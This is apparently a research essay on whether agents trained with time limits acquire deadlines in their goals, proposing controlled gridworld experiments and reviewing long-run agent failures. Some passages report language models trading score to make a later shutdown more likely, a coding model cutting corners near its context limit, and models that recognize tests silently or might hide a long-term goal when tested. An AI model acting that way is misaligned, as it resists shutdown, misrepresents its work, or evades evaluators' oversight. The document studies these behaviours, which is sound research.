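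The link between training length and stopping is weaker than the summary suggests. The 12K student had the shortest successful runs, averaging 10.8 turns, compared with 12.7 for the 16K student. On a task involving a text editor, the 4K student averaged 28 turns per run, more than any other student. About 78% of its successes came after a command error, a slightly higher share than for the 16K student, so it didn't generally give up when something went wrong.

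Longer training helped most clearly on tasks that take many turns. The 4K and 8K students never cracked the password of one encrypted archive, while the 12K student succeeded in four of eight attempts and the 16K student in five. Those two averaged 27 and 33 turns on the task. The shorter training data seems not to have taught this skill.

Over-persistence also depended on more than the cut-off. Dang and colleagues trained another student on the 8K data and then on the half of the 16K runs whose later parts were most predictable to the 8K student. The longest runs in its training data were the same length as those in the ordinary 16K student's. Both students solved a software-version problem in all eight attempts, but the new one took 9.9 turns on average and the ordinary one took 17.5.

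### Long runs that go wrong

An agent that doesn't stop early may still get worse as a run goes on. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on finding hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, an agent walked around a grid of letters and had to work out how each letter affected its score and energy. In another, it entered pairs of letter sequences and had to infer the five rules that transformed them.

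On the sequence task, the models averaged between 54 and 99 tool calls when they had to complete 50 experiments, and 18 to 25 when they could submit their conclusions at any time. Stopping early didn't always lower scores. On a third task, about alien genetics, DeepSeek-V3 went from 71 tool calls to 12 and scored slightly higher. An agent that is still pursuing a good result has little reason to continue if further experiments don't improve that result.

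More steps often didn't help. On the letter grid, GLM-4.5's average score rose to 7.3 points with 125 steps but fell to 6.6 with 150. On the genetics task, the model did best with 25 steps. Luo and colleagues attribute many failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent sticks to an early assumption or strategy and stops looking for alternatives. They found that GLM-4.5's choice of words became more predictable as a run continued, which fits this account. But text can also become more predictable because the agent fills in the same commands repeatedly.

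An agent stuck on one strategy can look as if it has changed its goal. If it keeps testing the same letter on the grid, an observer may think it wants to visit that letter. If it stops trying new experiments, it may seem to have lost interest in the rules. In both cases, it could still be trying to find the rules with a bad method.

The paper's evidence that long tasks cause the decline is weaker than it looks. GLM-4.5's normalized score fell from 34.4% with one hidden rule to 5.6% with five. But each rule was worth 20 points, so the agent earned 6.9 points out of 20 with one rule and 5.6 out of 100 with five. It also earned about 5.6 points with two, three or four rules. The percentage therefore fell mostly because the maximum score rose.

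Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured success against task length more directly, using 10,664 runs by nine models. The models were mostly small or a few generations old, so the success rates say little about current agents, but the ways in which they failed are still relevant. The starting point is that if each step succeeds with probability r and one error ruins the task, then

chance of success over H steps = rᴴ.

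If an agent has a probability r = 0.95 of getting each step right, and a task requires every step to be right, it succeeds on 66% of 8-step tasks, 44% of 16-step tasks and 19% of 32-step tasks. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer even though its reliability per step doesn't change.

Some of the measured declines were much steeper. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain of hidden links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two or four links and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. At the same reliability per step, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 links, but it managed only 13%. The success rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per chain length, but chance alone wouldn't explain so large a gap. The task had become longer, and the test gave the agent no reason to stop pursuing the target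 between 8 and 16 steps. Even so, such a sudden drop could easily be mistaken for a deadline in the agent's goal.

The share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. After such an error, an agent may carry out its next steps competently but start from a wrong number or link, which resembles goal misgeneralization. In 21% of runs, the agent wrote at least one turn that the software couldn't read as a valid action. In a log that recorded only valid actions, the agent would appear to do nothing on those turns.

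Mittal also compared three ways of presenting the same operations: one per turn with the full record, one per turn with a shortened record, and all in a single prompt. Success fell faster with the shortened record than with the full one. With the single prompt, it started lower but fell at about the same rate as with the full record. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters rather than the length of the context. The shortened record is poor evidence for this, because shortening it also removed information the agent may have needed. The single-prompt result is more informative, because it suggests that a failure at turn 16 may have nothing to do with how long the run has lasted.

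### Finished work that starts again

Missing information can make an agent continue for too long. In one of the training campaigns Yang and colleagues describe, the software was supposed to summarize the record whenever it became too long. The length of the requested summary didn't match the space available, so 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed, and the software then kept only a short fragment of the record.

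The agents repeated work they had already finished. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limits. Turn counts could also rise if training had made the agents more persistent or had taught them to collect reward by repeating themselves, so Yang and colleagues call a rise in turns "an ambiguous diagnostic". They point out that penalizing long runs wouldn't have restored the missing record.

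The agents' goal may not have changed. An agent that has to install a program and finds no record of having done so should install it, even if it has already done so twice. The recurrent models that failed beyond their training length had the opposite problem, because early text influenced them for too long. Either problem could affect a run past the training limit. Both tend to appear at a particular length, the first when the software starts to cut the record and the second when the model's memory reaches an unfamiliar state.

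Lost context can also make an agent stop. If the software deletes the part of the record that lists the remaining tasks, the agent may reasonably conclude from what is left that it has finished.

### Winding up before time runs out

Some recent models change their behavior when they appear to be nearing the end of their context window. In 2025, Cognition announced that it had rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company found that the model began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions as it neared the limit (Fortune, 2025). The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that little space was left, even if plenty remained.

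According to the blogger fischerafael in *The model that learned to worry*, the model gave precise estimates of how many tokens it had left but consistently underestimated the number. Cognition's remedy involved enabling a version with a one-million-token window. If that helped, the behavior depended on the model's estimate of its remaining space, which an experimenter can't determine from the actual limit.

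People call this behavior "context anxiety", though the model may not feel anything. *Lost in Context* (2026) looked for signs of it in several models' written reasoning as they solved puzzles. Models that expressed such worries gave shorter and less accurate answers, even on problems that needed long ones. This is a correlation, and difficult puzzles might cause both the worries and the mistakes.

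*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 hours to build software that serves a large language model to users, and told them to use all of it. The score was the income the software would earn. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most. At four lower settings it stopped after 3.8, 7.2, 9.4 and 10.9 hours, and the longer runs earned more. It stopped before the stated limit in all four cases, so it wasn't simply treating hour 12 as its deadline. It may have stopped because it judged the work good enough or because it had a habit of finishing.

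GPT-6.1 Sol usually worked on its 12-hour task until a few minutes before the deadline. In one run of the same task, it misread how much time had passed and stopped after 7.5 hours. On a graph of its activity, this mistake would look like a goal that ended at that point.

These reports show that a model's estimate of the time or space it has left can change what it does, and that the estimate can be wrong. Some language models therefore meet one of the conditions for an implicit deadline, which is that they can act on an estimate of how much of the run remains. But an agent that finishes its work as the limit approaches may simply expect that it won't be able to act afterward, and may still care about what happens then. The summaries that Sonnet 4.5 wrote near its limit could help whoever continued the work, whether a person or the same model with more free context. An agent that didn't care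 about anything after the limit would have no reason to write them, though it might do so out of habit.

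## Controls that separate a deadline from a breakdown

An agent may stop collecting coins after step T because its goal has a deadline, its memory has drifted, or its value estimates are wrong. One run past T isn't enough to tell which, but several comparisons together can rule out some of these explanations.

The experiment below is a proposal, but parts of it have precedents. Shah and colleagues tested agents with three training lengths on runs of a single length, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu gave text models practice with late memory states. No published study seems to have combined such controls in a coin-collecting agent, or offered an agent a trade between coins before its training time limit and coins after it.

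### The task and the agents

The task is the usual coin grid, except that a stone appears on an empty square every 20 steps, up to 20 stones. The agent has to walk around the stones, but they never cut off part of the grid. They make late situations differ from early ones, since a 200-step episode ends with ten stones and a 400-step run reaches 20. The number of stones also roughly shows how much time has passed, so a second version of the task leaves them out.

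The agents have an LSTM and no time input, so they can track time only through their memory or the stones. Training treats timeouts as terminations, because partial-episode bootstrapping would train the agents as if coins after step T counted. Most of the agents use PPO, which doesn't use value estimates to choose actions during a test run, while others use Q-learning, which does. If only the Q-learning agents stop after T, the likely cause is an error in their value estimates.

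It would also help to test agents whose goals the experimenter already knows. Two groups can train on 2,000-step runs. In the first, coins stop giving reward after step 200 and each move is penalized by a hundredth of a coin's reward, so the agents learn to stop moving. In the second, coins always give reward. To imitate a breakdown, the experimenter can add growing noise to the memory of some agents from the second group after step 200. A control that can't distinguish these three cases is no use on agents with unknown goals. Carlsmith discusses this general approach under the name "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a trait in order to study it.

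### Changing the time limit

The main groups train with limits of 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps, and every agent then runs for 2,000 steps. All groups should train for the same total number of steps, so the 100-step group goes through four times as many episodes as the 400-step group. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends comparing agents by steps for this reason.

If every group slows down around step 400, when the last stones appear, the stones are probably in the way and the training limit has little to do with it. A software fault at a fixed step would also affect all groups at the same time. If the change comes soon after step 100 in one group and soon after step 400 in another, its cause must depend on the training limit. Memory failure could still be the cause, because Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's text models also broke down past their training length when that length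 was too short for the model's size. Longer training texts made this less likely, so memory failure might affect only the groups with short limits.

Another group trains with a limit drawn at random for each episode, between 100 and 300 steps. Like the group whose limit is always 300, these agents have trained on runs of up to 300 steps, but they have had less practice near the end of that range. If the fixed-limit agents stop soon after step 300 and the random-limit agents carry on, lack of practice with late memories probably isn't the cause. If both groups stop there, the cause could still be either a deadline at 300 or a memory failure.

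Ending each episode with a probability of 1 in 200 at every step would be simpler, but about 13% of episodes would then last more than 400 steps. The agents would get practice with long runs as well as an unpredictable limit, and the experimenter couldn't tell which had mattered. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) compared resets of this kind in a gridworld with fixed-interval resets at the same average rate. It studied how fast agents learn, not what goals they acquire. It argues that resets can change how information about reward spreads during learning, which is a reason to check that all the groups are equally skilled before step T.

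### Swapping memories and surroundings

In an ordinary overrun, the agent's memory gets older while the grid fills with stones. The experimenter can separate the two effects by testing both fresh and old memory on both empty and stone-filled grids.

| | Few stones | 20 stones |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | The start of a normal episode | Tests the crowded grid alone |
| Memory after 400 steps | Tests the old memory alone | An ordinary overrun |

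To test a fresh memory in a late-type state, the experimenter puts 20 stones on the grid and starts the agent with an empty memory. To test an old memory in an early-type state, the experimenter runs the agent for 400 steps and then removes the stones without clearing its memory. This removal could confuse the agent, because in training the stones disappeared only at a reset, which also emptied its memory. The experimenter should therefore also try removing the stones at step 100, when the agent ought to be fully competent. If the agent gets lost then too, the removal is causing trouble.

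If an agent collects coins on the crowded grid with an empty memory but not with an old one, the old memory is causing the failure. It may contain a clock that has passed the agent's deadline, or it may have drifted into states that the policy can't use. If the agent fails with either memory, the layout may be too unfamiliar, or the agent may be inferring the elapsed time from the stones.

A less drastic swap replaces the agent's memory with one built from only the last 20 steps. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used a similar comparison for text and called the result effective remembrance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities with the full memory and those with the rebuilt one. If the full memory gives a 70% chance of moving up and 10% for each other direction, while the rebuilt memory gives 70% for moving right and 10% for each other direction, effective remembrance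 is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. For a skilled coin collector, effective remembrance should be close to 0, since the best move depends only on where things are now.

A high value after step T would show that something from long ago is affecting the agent's moves, but not what, because tracking the time since the reset also requires information from long ago. To help tell a deadline from drift, the experimenter can plot the value at every step. A precise deadline would produce a sudden jump, while drift would more likely produce a gradual rise. But a deadline that depended on an imprecise internal clock could also look gradual, at least when averaged over many runs.

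### Practice with long runs, without rewards

State passing repaired the text models by starting them with memory left over from other texts. If an experimenter did the same with a coin-collecting agent and continued ordinary training, the agent would earn reward for coins while its memory indicated that step T had passed. This would repair the memory, but it would also train away any deadline in the agent's goal.

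A safer version leaves out the rewards. The agent runs for 2,000 steps at a time and trains only to predict its next view of the grid. A penalty discourages changes to its action probabilities during the first T steps, so that its ordinary behavior stays the same. This gives the memory practice with long runs, and no update depends on how many coins the agent has collected. If the agent stopped after step T before this practice but continues past it afterward, memory drift becomes the better explanation for the stopping.

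But even this practice could remove a deadline by accident. Suppose the agent stops when a number in its memory, which rises slightly on each step, passes a certain level. Predicting the next view of a grid without stones doesn't require that number, so the practice may stop it from rising. The agent would then continue because it could no longer track time, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had never had a deadline. On the grid with stones, the number would help predict when the next stone will appear, so the practice might preserve it or make it more precise.

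The experimenter should therefore check whether the elapsed time can still be read from the agent's memory after the practice. The comparison agents with a known deadline should go through the same practice. If they start collecting coins after step 200, the practice removes deadlines, so this control can't be used as evidence against a deadline.

### Testing skill separately

A simple test of competence is to vary how hard the coins are to reach after step T, with some one step away and others 15 steps away behind stones. An agent that has partly lost its ability to navigate should still take most of the near coins. An agent with a deadline has no reason to pursue either kind, although if it wanders at random, it would take a neighboring coin on its next move about a quarter of the time. A surviving habit could produce the same pattern as partial loss of skill, since short, familiar movements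 may be the easiest to repeat.

The other option is to tune the agent briefly, as in Shah and colleagues' definition of capability. Tuning on coins could remove a deadline, so the experimenter takes away the coins and rewards the agent for reaching red squares, but only after step T. The fewer updates the agent needs compared with an untrained one, the more of its ability to navigate remained.

The experimenter then freezes the policy and puts the coins back without the red squares. If the agent can reach red squares after step T but ignores coins, it hasn't simply lost the ability to move around. But the tuning may have taught it to ignore coins. Tuning a copy of the agent on red squares before step T would reveal this, because the copy would ignore coins too. If the original agent goes back to collecting coins after tuning, the result is ambiguous again, because the tuning may have repaired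 its memory or removed a deadline that covered everything.

### Coins now or coins after the limit

Another test happens before the agent reaches its time limit. Carlsmith suggested that some experiments would need models that can consider questions like "should I sacrifice x gold coins now for y gold coins later?" The experimenter can build this trade into the grid.

Sometimes a silver plate and a green plate appear at equal distances from the agent. The silver plate pays two coins immediately. The green plate pays ten coins after 20, 50 or 100 steps, and a number on the plate shows the delay. When the agent steps on one plate, both disappear. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten coins in 100 steps are worth about 3.7 coins now, so green is the better choice at every delay if the payment counts and arrives.

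In training, the plates appear only when the delayed payment would arrive before the reset, so an agent that chooses green always receives it. If the plates also appeared near the end of an episode, training could teach the agent to choose silver there, and the test would only measure whether it had learned to do so. In the test, the plates can appear at any step up to T. The table shows what agents with three different goals should choose if T is 200.

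| Step | Delay | Payment arrives | Timeless goal | Deadline at 200 | 60-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Step 100 | Green | Green | Green |
| 50 | 100 | Step 150 | Green | Green | Silver |
| 170 | 20 | Step 190 | Green | Green | Green |
| 170 | 50 | Step 220 | Green | Silver | Green |
| 170 | 100 | Step 270 | Green | Silver | Silver |

This test can be more informative than an overrun because it's clearer what an agent with a deadline should do. After step 200, the agent has no reason to prefer any action, so it might do anything. At step 170 it still cares about coins, so it should take two coins paid by step 200 over ten paid later. It is also still in its training conditions, so its memory and skills should be intact. Neither memory drift nor a lost skill would make an agent switch to silver exactly when the payment date passes step 200.

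The test fails if the agent never learned that anything follows step T. Every episode it has experienced ended there. It may choose silver at step 170 because it expects the reset to cancel the payment, even if it cares about coins at step 220 as much as any others.

One remedy is to let some training runs continue to step 600. The agent learns to predict what it will see throughout the run, but only rewards up to step 200 affect how it learns to act. An agent that plans using its predictions could then discover that green plates still give reward after step 200. A PPO agent would gain little, because it doesn't use such predictions to choose its actions. This remedy also makes it harder to say how long the incentivized episode is, since events after step 200 now affect some of the updates, though not through reward.

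A simple agent may also choose green out of habit. Green was the better choice every time the agent saw the plates, and nothing in training required it to compare the payment date with the time limit. A switch to silver at the right moment would therefore be much stronger evidence than a steady preference for green.

### Existing experiments with a choice of run length

The closest existing experiments let agents change how long a run lasts. To train agents that wouldn't resist being shut down, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used gridworlds with coins and a button that delays the end of the run. In one gridworld, the run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, which gives it time to reach a more valuable coin. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to larger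 agents that received the remaining time as an input, and tested them on 200 new gridworlds. Agents with an ordinary reward for coins almost always chose the same run length each time they faced the same gridworld.

These agents had learned to compare longer and shorter runs. But every coin came before the end of the run the agent had chosen, and training had rewarded the same kind of choice. The results therefore don't show how the agents would value coins that arrive after a limit they had never passed.

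A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested whether language models would give up some of their score to make a later shutdown more likely. In one example, a model writing a speech will score 4 if it is shut down early, which has a 60% chance of happening, and 9 if it is shut down late. By giving up a point in either case, it can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, which raises its expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. Before training meant to make them indifferent to run length, Qwen3-8B made such trades with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.42. After the training, the figures were 0.30 and 0.23. The prompt described the later period, which avoids the problem of agents that have never encountered anything after T. But because the models knew about that period only from the prompt, their choices provide little evidence about what episode length taught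 them.

Language models may also misunderstand such a trade. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered a small model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet, but the model still chose the larger one 47–53% of the time. It was mostly responding to the order of the options. Several leading models got 95–100% of these questions right. A tester should therefore first confirm that the agent can handle a stated deadline, and should also swap the order of the options or the positions of the plates on the grid.

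### What each explanation predicts

The table brings the predictions together. "Continues" means that the agent keeps collecting coins after step T.

| Test | Timeless goal | Deadline at T | Short lookahead | Memory drift | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several values of T | Continues in every group | Stops near each group's T, unless habit takes over | Continues in every group | Breaks down some time after T, perhaps only in groups with short limits | Changes after each group's T, but only in Q-learning agents |
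| Random T | Continues | Stops near the longest limit, or not at all | Continues | Breaks down after the longest limit | Changes after the longest limit |
| Empty memory after T | Continues | Starts collecting again | Continues | Starts collecting again | Starts again if the old memory caused the error |
| Practice without rewards | Continues | Still stops, if its clock survives | Continues | Continues | Could go either way |
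| Near and distant coins after T | Takes both | Ignores both, unless habit takes over | Takes those within range | Takes more of the near ones | No clear pattern |
| Plates before T | Green | Silver if the payment comes after T | Silver for long delays at any step | Green | Usually green |

Some agents would still be impossible to tell apart. An agent with a timeless goal gives the same results as one with a deadline after step 2,000 or one with a lookahead much longer than 100 steps. So does an agent with a deadline at T if its habits are strong enough to keep it collecting coins and choosing green. A deadline and a firm expectation that nothing will happen after T both lead an agent to choose silver.

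A deadline and memory drift are also hard to separate in an agent that chooses green out of habit. Both can make it stop soon after its own T and start again once its memory is cleared. If the practice without rewards erases clocks, both kinds of agent will keep going afterwards. In Q-learning agents, memory drift and value error may be the same fault, because a drifted memory gives the network unfamiliar inputs, which make its value estimates wrong.

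### Counting agents, not runs

The experimenter should count trained agents, not test runs. With 20 agents and 1,000 runs of each, the sample size for a claim about the training method is 20.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains how many agents such a claim needs. The calculation uses σ, the standard deviation of the results across independently trained agents, and Δ, the difference the experimenter wants to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula comes to about

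agents per group = 16 × (σ/Δ)².

At the variance the guide measured, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 training runs per group, and detecting a gain of two points takes about a hundred. For the coin collectors, the measure could be the change in coins collected from the 100 steps before T to the 100 steps after. If this change has a standard deviation of three coins across agents, detecting a three-coin difference between groups takes 16 agents per group, and detecting a one-coin difference takes about 144.

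Small samples can be misleading even when they look consistent. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, two tasks had wider confidence intervals with 20 agents than with three, because the first three happened to have similar results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims and that 30 can be too few if the results are very uneven. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, found that confidence intervals made by repeatedly resampling the results needed at least 100 agents per algorithm and task to be reliable.

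*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a design that would suit the coin experiment. It trains 50 agents per variant of its method, starts matching agents from the same random numbers, and analyzes the differences within each pair. It also reports an interval for yes-or-no outcomes. If none of the 50 agents does something, the true rate for newly trained agents could still be as high as 7.1%. So even if all 50 coin collectors in a group continued past step T, the same training method could give a few agents in a hundred a deadline.

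Averages could hide the most interesting result, a split between agents that stop and agents that continue. If half of the agents stop at step 200 and the rest continue as before, the average rate falls by half, just as it would if every agent slowed to half its rate. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends plotting individual runs, and reporting tolerance intervals when the behavior of each agent matters. A tolerance interval describes the range that most agents fall into, whereas a confidence interval describes the uncertainty about their average.

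### Measuring goals through pairs of objects

Counting the coins an agent collects doesn't measure what it prefers. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured preferences by making agents choose between two objects. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a small maze. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two goals in sequence. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. In each episode, they recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

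They turned these results into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The probability of choosing object A over object B is

1/(1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

"Neither" counts as a third object with a fixed score of 0, so an object with a score of 400 beats it 10 times out of 11. Scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the other pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even among objects they had never trained on. Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents trained on two goals in sequence still valued features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them.

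This study didn't test for a deadline, because its test runs were no longer than its training episodes. Its agents also had no memory and no clock, so they couldn't have acted on a deadline. But the method would work well in an overrun. For example, the experimenter could make gold coins worth three times as much as silver ones and offer the agent one of each before and after step T.

| | Gold | Silver | Neither |
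|---|---|---|---|
| Before T | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After T, some skill lost | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| After T, no preference left | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In this invented example, the agent fails to reach a coin in half of the later runs, whether it has lost some of its skill or is wandering at random. The agent that has lost some skill still goes for gold four times as often as silver, which suggests that coins still matter to it, while the wandering agent reaches both equally often. A complete loss of skill would also produce an even split, so the ratio of gold to silver helps only if the agent still has some skill.

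Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist suggests adding a group of agents that could train first with a limit of 100 steps and then with a limit of 400. If these agents slowed down after step 100 more than agents trained only with the 400-step limit, the earlier limit would still be affecting them. Memory drift would be a poor explanation, because both groups would have recently practiced with memories up to 400 steps old. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random seed, relying on the large number of combinations to even out chance effects. The coin experiment has far fewer combinations, so it would need many agents for each.

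### Agents that recognize the test

A language model, unlike a coin-collecting agent, can suspect that an overrun is a test. If every training run ended by turn 200, reaching turn 300 is an obvious sign that something is different. The model could then stop working to hide a long-term goal, or continue in order to seem diligent.

A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which they mentioned the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Asking a model during an overrun isn't a good solution, because the question changes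 the input and may make the model suspect a test.

Reading the answer from the model's internal activity doesn't work reliably yet either. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and to keep the subject out of its written reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably detect this recognition from the network's activity before the sign appeared. The trained model also relied on obvious cues. It used the sign on 99.7% of questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam but in only 0.2% of runs on an agentic test, which is closer to an overrun.

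A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that models' statements about being tested have little effect on their behavior. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

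Random training limits would make an overrun less conspicuous, at least up to the longest run in training. Carlsmith also suggests "honest tests", which try to reveal a model's goals without deceiving it. For an overrun, the experimenter could truthfully tell the model that the run will continue past the usual limit and that nothing it does will affect its training. The model would then know that later outcomes are possible, which it must know to choose between coins now and coins later. But it would have to believe the experimenter, and a model trying to protect its goals might still have reasons to behave as it did in training.
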